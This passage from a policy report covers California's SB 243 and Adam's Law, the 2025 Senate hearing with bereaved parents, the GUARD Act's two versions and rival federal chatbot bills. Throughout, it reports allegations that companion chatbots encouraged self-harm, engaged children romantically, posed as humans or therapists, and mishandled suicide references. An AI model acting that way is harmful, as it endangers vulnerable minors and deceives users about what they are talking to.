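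The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, argued that the rule on rewards, the suicide protocol and the warning about minors all violated the First Amendment. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff expected the AI notice to survive a challenge, because courts are more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts. They were less sure about the reporting requirement, since a federal appeals court had recently blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled categories of speech. Requiring companies to count referrals instead of conversations about suicide may reduce that risk. Some of these objections would be weaker if courts came to share the doubt Judge Conway raised in Garcia's case about whether chatbot output is speech.

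### The vetoed bill

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An early version would have created a state board to regulate AI products for children and prohibited companion chatbots likely to make a child emotionally attached to them. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the final bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such products at all.

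In May 2025, before SB 243, New York adopted a narrower law on AI companions, although Padilla calls SB 243 the first law of its kind in the country. The New York law requires suicide protocols and reminders that the companion is not human, and it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

### Adam's Law

In 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on proposed chatbot rules that built on SB 243, and Padilla welcomed the proposal (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*). Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then wrote SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*), and Newsom signed it on 10 September. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens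 from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) covers much more of what Garcia complained about than SB 243 does. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, children will be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest in a child, or trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, with an exception for regulated medical devices.

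If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Parental alerts are therefore optional at that stage, although Lecher describes them as mandatory. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must try to notify a parent.

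Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation does not apply. Claims for emotional harm require serious distress.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, but California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the text appears to leave six months with neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits. The suicide protocol continues throughout.

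The new law requires the independent audits that the legislature had cut from SB 243. The first are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI never earned close to that much, so a company of its size would not need an audit until then.

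## The Senate hearing and the GUARD Act

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their sons. Bergman's firm represented two of them and announced three more suits against Character.AI that day. Six weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act. Blumenthal has since said that the bill came partly from the hearing. Character.AI gave the families less credit for its own changes. The bill has not become law.

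### Who testified

Hawley chairs the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which held the hearing. Five witnesses spoke, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025):

- Megan Garcia;
- a mother from East Texas, one of the plaintiffs in the December 2024 suit, who appeared as Jane Doe and later campaigned under her own name, Mandi Furniss;
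- Matthew Raine, whose family was suing OpenAI through a different law firm;
- Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media;
- Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association.

Raine, Torney and Prinstein were not Bergman's clients and had no apparent link to his cases, but much of the written evidence came from those cases. Garcia and Furniss attached court papers to their statements, which together fill about 550 of the nearly 600 pages of prepared testimony. Torney also mentioned Juliana Peralta, whose family's suit had become public only that day.

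### What Bergman's clients told senators

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia repeated the main allegations of her suit and described an obstacle she had met in it. Her lawyers had read messages that her son sent shortly before he died, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She asked Congress to:

1. protect state product liability and consumer protection law, so that families could hold AI companies responsible;
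2. stop chatbots from producing "romantic or sensual" replies to children;
3. require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols;
4. give parents access to their children's data;
5. make clear that the First Amendment does not protect the exploitation of children through AI products;
6. keep investigating the industry.

Furniss said in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that Garcia had given her the courage to sue. Her teenage son, who has autism, had become paranoid and begun harming himself within months of downloading Character.AI, and was living in a residential treatment centre. She had limited his screen time, used parental controls and kept him off social media.

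She then described how the company had fought her case. It insisted on arbitration, a private alternative to court, because her son had supposedly accepted a contract at 15 that limited the company's liability to $100. She said the company made clear that her family would otherwise face years of appeals. When the family began an arbitration to have the contract declared void, the company refused to take part. It also made her son answer lawyers' questions under oath in a pretrial deposition, against the advice of his mental health team.

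Hawley called the $100 an offer, and Furniss agreed when he asked. In her written testimony, however, she described a cap on liability, not an offer to settle. No one from Character.AI was there to give the company's account. Hawley said he had invited company representatives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but none testified.

Furniss asked for independent certification of AI products before release, clear liability for harm and a guarantee that families could go to court. Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, also favoured lawsuits. He described his AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, and said giving victims "a day in court" was the quickest solution. Hawley said letting victims sue was "the reform we ought to start with". Blumenthal rejected the defence, used by Character.AI against Garcia, that a chatbot is a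 service and not a product. He compared an unsafe chatbot to a car with defective brakes.

These remarks resemble Bergman's own argument for product liability. The GUARD Act would instead ban AI companions for minors and leave enforcement to the government. It would not give families a new right to sue or prohibit forced arbitration.

### Where the ban came from

Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, asked each witness for the one change that would help most. Garcia called for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, which went further than her written requests. Torney asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors", the closest match to the bill's central rule. Prinstein wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human and a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists, and the bill included versions of both. Raine questioned whether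 young people needed AI companions at all. Witnesses outside Bergman's cases therefore supported the bill's main ideas.

The senators were also responding to Meta. Leaked guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and two whistleblowers had told senators a week earlier that Meta suppressed research on harm to young users. Torney said that in Common Sense Media's tests, Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide.

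Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with parents beside him. Garcia spoke at the news conference, according to Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*. In the press release *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley thanked "parents and survivors" for their support and Britt cited "multiple alarming incidents" in recent months, but neither mentioned a lawsuit.

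When the full Judiciary Committee considered the bill on 30 April 2026, Blumenthal said it had "directly resulted" from his work with Hawley, including the hearing with Raine, Garcia and Furniss (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). In the same remarks, he said that he and Hawley had begun working on AI in 2023, before any of the families sued.

Blumenthal's statement is good evidence that the families' testimony mattered, though he was speaking in front of the parents and had reason to be generous. It is weaker evidence that the lawsuits mattered, since he gave Raine the same credit as Bergman's two clients. Still, the lawsuits had made both clients' stories public and supplied most of the documents they gave the Senate. Of the seven senators who attended the hearing, all but Klobuchar eventually sponsored the bill.

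### What the bill would do

AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the October 2025 text of the bill as *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025). The committee replaced that text, and the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions.

Both versions of the bill define a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive replies that its maker has not fully determined. They exclude narrow tools, such as a store's chatbot that can discuss only orders and returns. An AI companion is a chatbot with additional features. The committee changed the definition of a companion, along with much else in the bill.

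| Subject | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported by the committee, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Gives human-like replies, with a design that encourages or enables simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows lasting affection, engages with a user's emotional disclosures, or presents a lasting character as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
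| Who needs an account and proof of age | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Proof of age | Government identification or another reliable method; every user must pass every check the company uses | Identification, bank, device or app store records based on identification, or another commercially reasonable method |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
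| Sexual content crime | Offering a chatbot that risks inducing minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexual conduct, or to make or send sexual images | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct, erotically describes or simulates it to them, or gives them such material |
| Self-harm and violence crime | Offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to do these things or commit homicide |
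| Highest fine or civil penalty | $100,000 for each offence or violation | $250,000 for each offence or violation |

For either crime, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. The punishment would be a fine, with no prison time.

Both versions share several rules. Companies must freeze existing accounts on the day the law takes effect, 180 days after enactment, and restore each one only after checking the user's age. The original applies this to every chatbot account and the revision only to companion accounts. A birthdate typed in by the user is not enough. Companies must keep anyone the check identifies as under 18 off their AI companions. No chatbot may claim to be human when a user asks, or pose as a licensed professional, even with adults. Chatbots must also regularly tell users that they do not provide medical, legal,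 financial or psychological services.

The US Attorney General could sue for penalties, restitution and court orders, while state attorneys general could seek only court orders. State laws that protect users at least as well as the bill does would remain in force. The bill partly meets Garcia's first request, but it does not give parents access to their children's data or require safety testing.

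The committee narrowed the bill in most respects and raised the penalties, but the new definition of a companion no longer depends on what the company designed the product to do. If a 16-year-old regularly confides in a general homework assistant and it responds warmly, those responses could be enough to make it a companion. Under the first version, the company could have argued that it had not designed the assistant for companionship.

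### What Character.AI would have had to change

Character.AI's characters would almost certainly have counted as companions under either version. The company announced its own ban on open-ended chat for under-18s the day after the bill appeared, so it adopted a similar age limit without waiting for Congress. The bill would have made that limit compulsory and added several duties:

- **Checking everyone.** The company would have had to freeze adults' accounts as well as children's until users proved their age. Its own system asks for a face scan or document only if its estimate from behaviour leaves doubt. The first version would probably have ruled that out, because every user had to pass every check. The second allows companies to combine methods, but a behavioural estimate would still have to identify adults with "reasonable certainty".
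- **More notices.** Character.AI already told users in every chat that characters were not real, and notified them after an hour. The first version would have required a notice every half hour. Both versions would have added warnings about professional advice to every conversation, not only those with characters called "therapist" or "doctor".
- **Honest characters.** A character would have had to admit to being AI if a user asked, even in role play between the service and an adult.

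The bill might have allowed Stories, the company's guided format for teenagers. Software counts as a chatbot only if it accepts open-ended input, so a story in which the user only picks from set choices would probably fall outside the definition. The format would have been harder to defend if teenagers could type freely to a character within a story.

Like the company's own ban, the bill's ban would have applied only when an age check identified a user as a minor. If a company's reasonable age check mistook a 15-year-old for an adult, letting that child chat would not by itself have broken the ban. The bill would still have prevented Character.AI from relying on a false birthdate, the loophole that Kentucky's attorney general later alleged.

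The penalties could have been large for a company of Character.AI's size. The bill does not specify whether to count violations by child, by conversation or in some other way. If the company had knowingly let 100 minors use companions, and a court had counted one violation per child, the maximum civil penalty would have been $10 million under the first version and $25 million under the second, almost five times the company's best monthly revenue.

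### Privacy, free speech and breadth

To keep children out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Under the first version of the bill, anyone who wanted to ask a general-purpose chatbot a question would have needed an account and proof of age. The committee removed much of this burden by limiting the checks to companion chatbots, but people often tell companions things they would not want linked to their identity. Both versions would require companies to collect as little age data as possible, encrypt it when sending it, keep it no longer than necessary and never sell or share it. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak, but users would still have to give up their anonymity.

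Ambrose (2026) criticizes age verification and blanket bans in chatbot bills generally in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying ineffective rules from social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork of rules. The GUARD Act would not prevent this, because it leaves equally strict or stricter state laws in place.

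Furniss's testimony challenges the case for parental controls, since she had used them and they had not protected her son. Hawley made the same point at the hearing. Better controls might still work, but her family's experience explains why the parents wanted companies to take more responsibility.

The free speech objection remains unsettled. The bill would restrict what minors can read and require adults to identify themselves before using a lawful service. Blumenthal expected opponents to raise the First Amendment and urged senators to "stand strong" and listen to the families, but he did not give a legal answer. The bill's text gives part of one by declaring that protecting children from these products is "a compelling governmental interest", which is one requirement of the strictest test courts apply to limits on speech. The government would also have to show that the limits were narrow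 enough, which the committee's cuts would make easier.

The committee also made a small change to the definition of a chatbot. The original described software that "produces new expressive content or responses", while the revision mentions only "responses". Companies could have quoted the original wording as an admission by Congress that chatbot output is expression, which Judge Conway left undecided in Garcia's case. The committee may have wanted to avoid that, although the new wording would not bind a court.

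Prinstein, by contrast, told senators that the problem was programming rather than content, specifically the programming that keeps children engaged and persuades them they are talking to a human. This resembles Bergman's distinction between design and speech, and it is just as hard to apply when a chatbot's design consists largely of what it writes. For example, the reported definition of a companion depends partly on "responses suggesting affection", which a court could treat as a rule about words.

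### Rival bills

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credits the families' testimony for the result. Days before the vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would require "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use of chatbots. It would also limit manipulative features and ban advertising targeted at minors, but it would not ban companions.

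Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the Cruz-Schatz bill. Garcia, Furniss, and Matthew Raine and his wife, Maria, wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees in favour of the GUARD Act. Without naming the rival bill, they criticized proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". Bergman's clients were therefore still helping to press for the stricter bill months after agreeing to settle with Character.AI.

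The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the milder approach as well. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argued that Congress should not impose a single system of parental control. Other senators offered further alternatives that summer:

- John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, a framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
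- Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July.

In June the House of Representatives passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It includes a revised version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a long-running proposal to make social media safer for children. Blumenthal called this revision "dead in the Senate" before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the package, which McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, described as an attempt to control web browsing and private messaging.

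The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). The committee advanced four child safety proposals that day, including KOSA, covering addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The two chambers disagree most about whether platforms should have a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate's KOSA includes one, and members of each chamber call the issue a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. An earlier version passed the Senate 91–3 but failed in the House, so the GUARD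 Act's unanimous committee vote is little indication of whether it will become law.

The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026, which makes it eligible for a vote by the full chamber. As of early December, neither it nor any rival bill had become law. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
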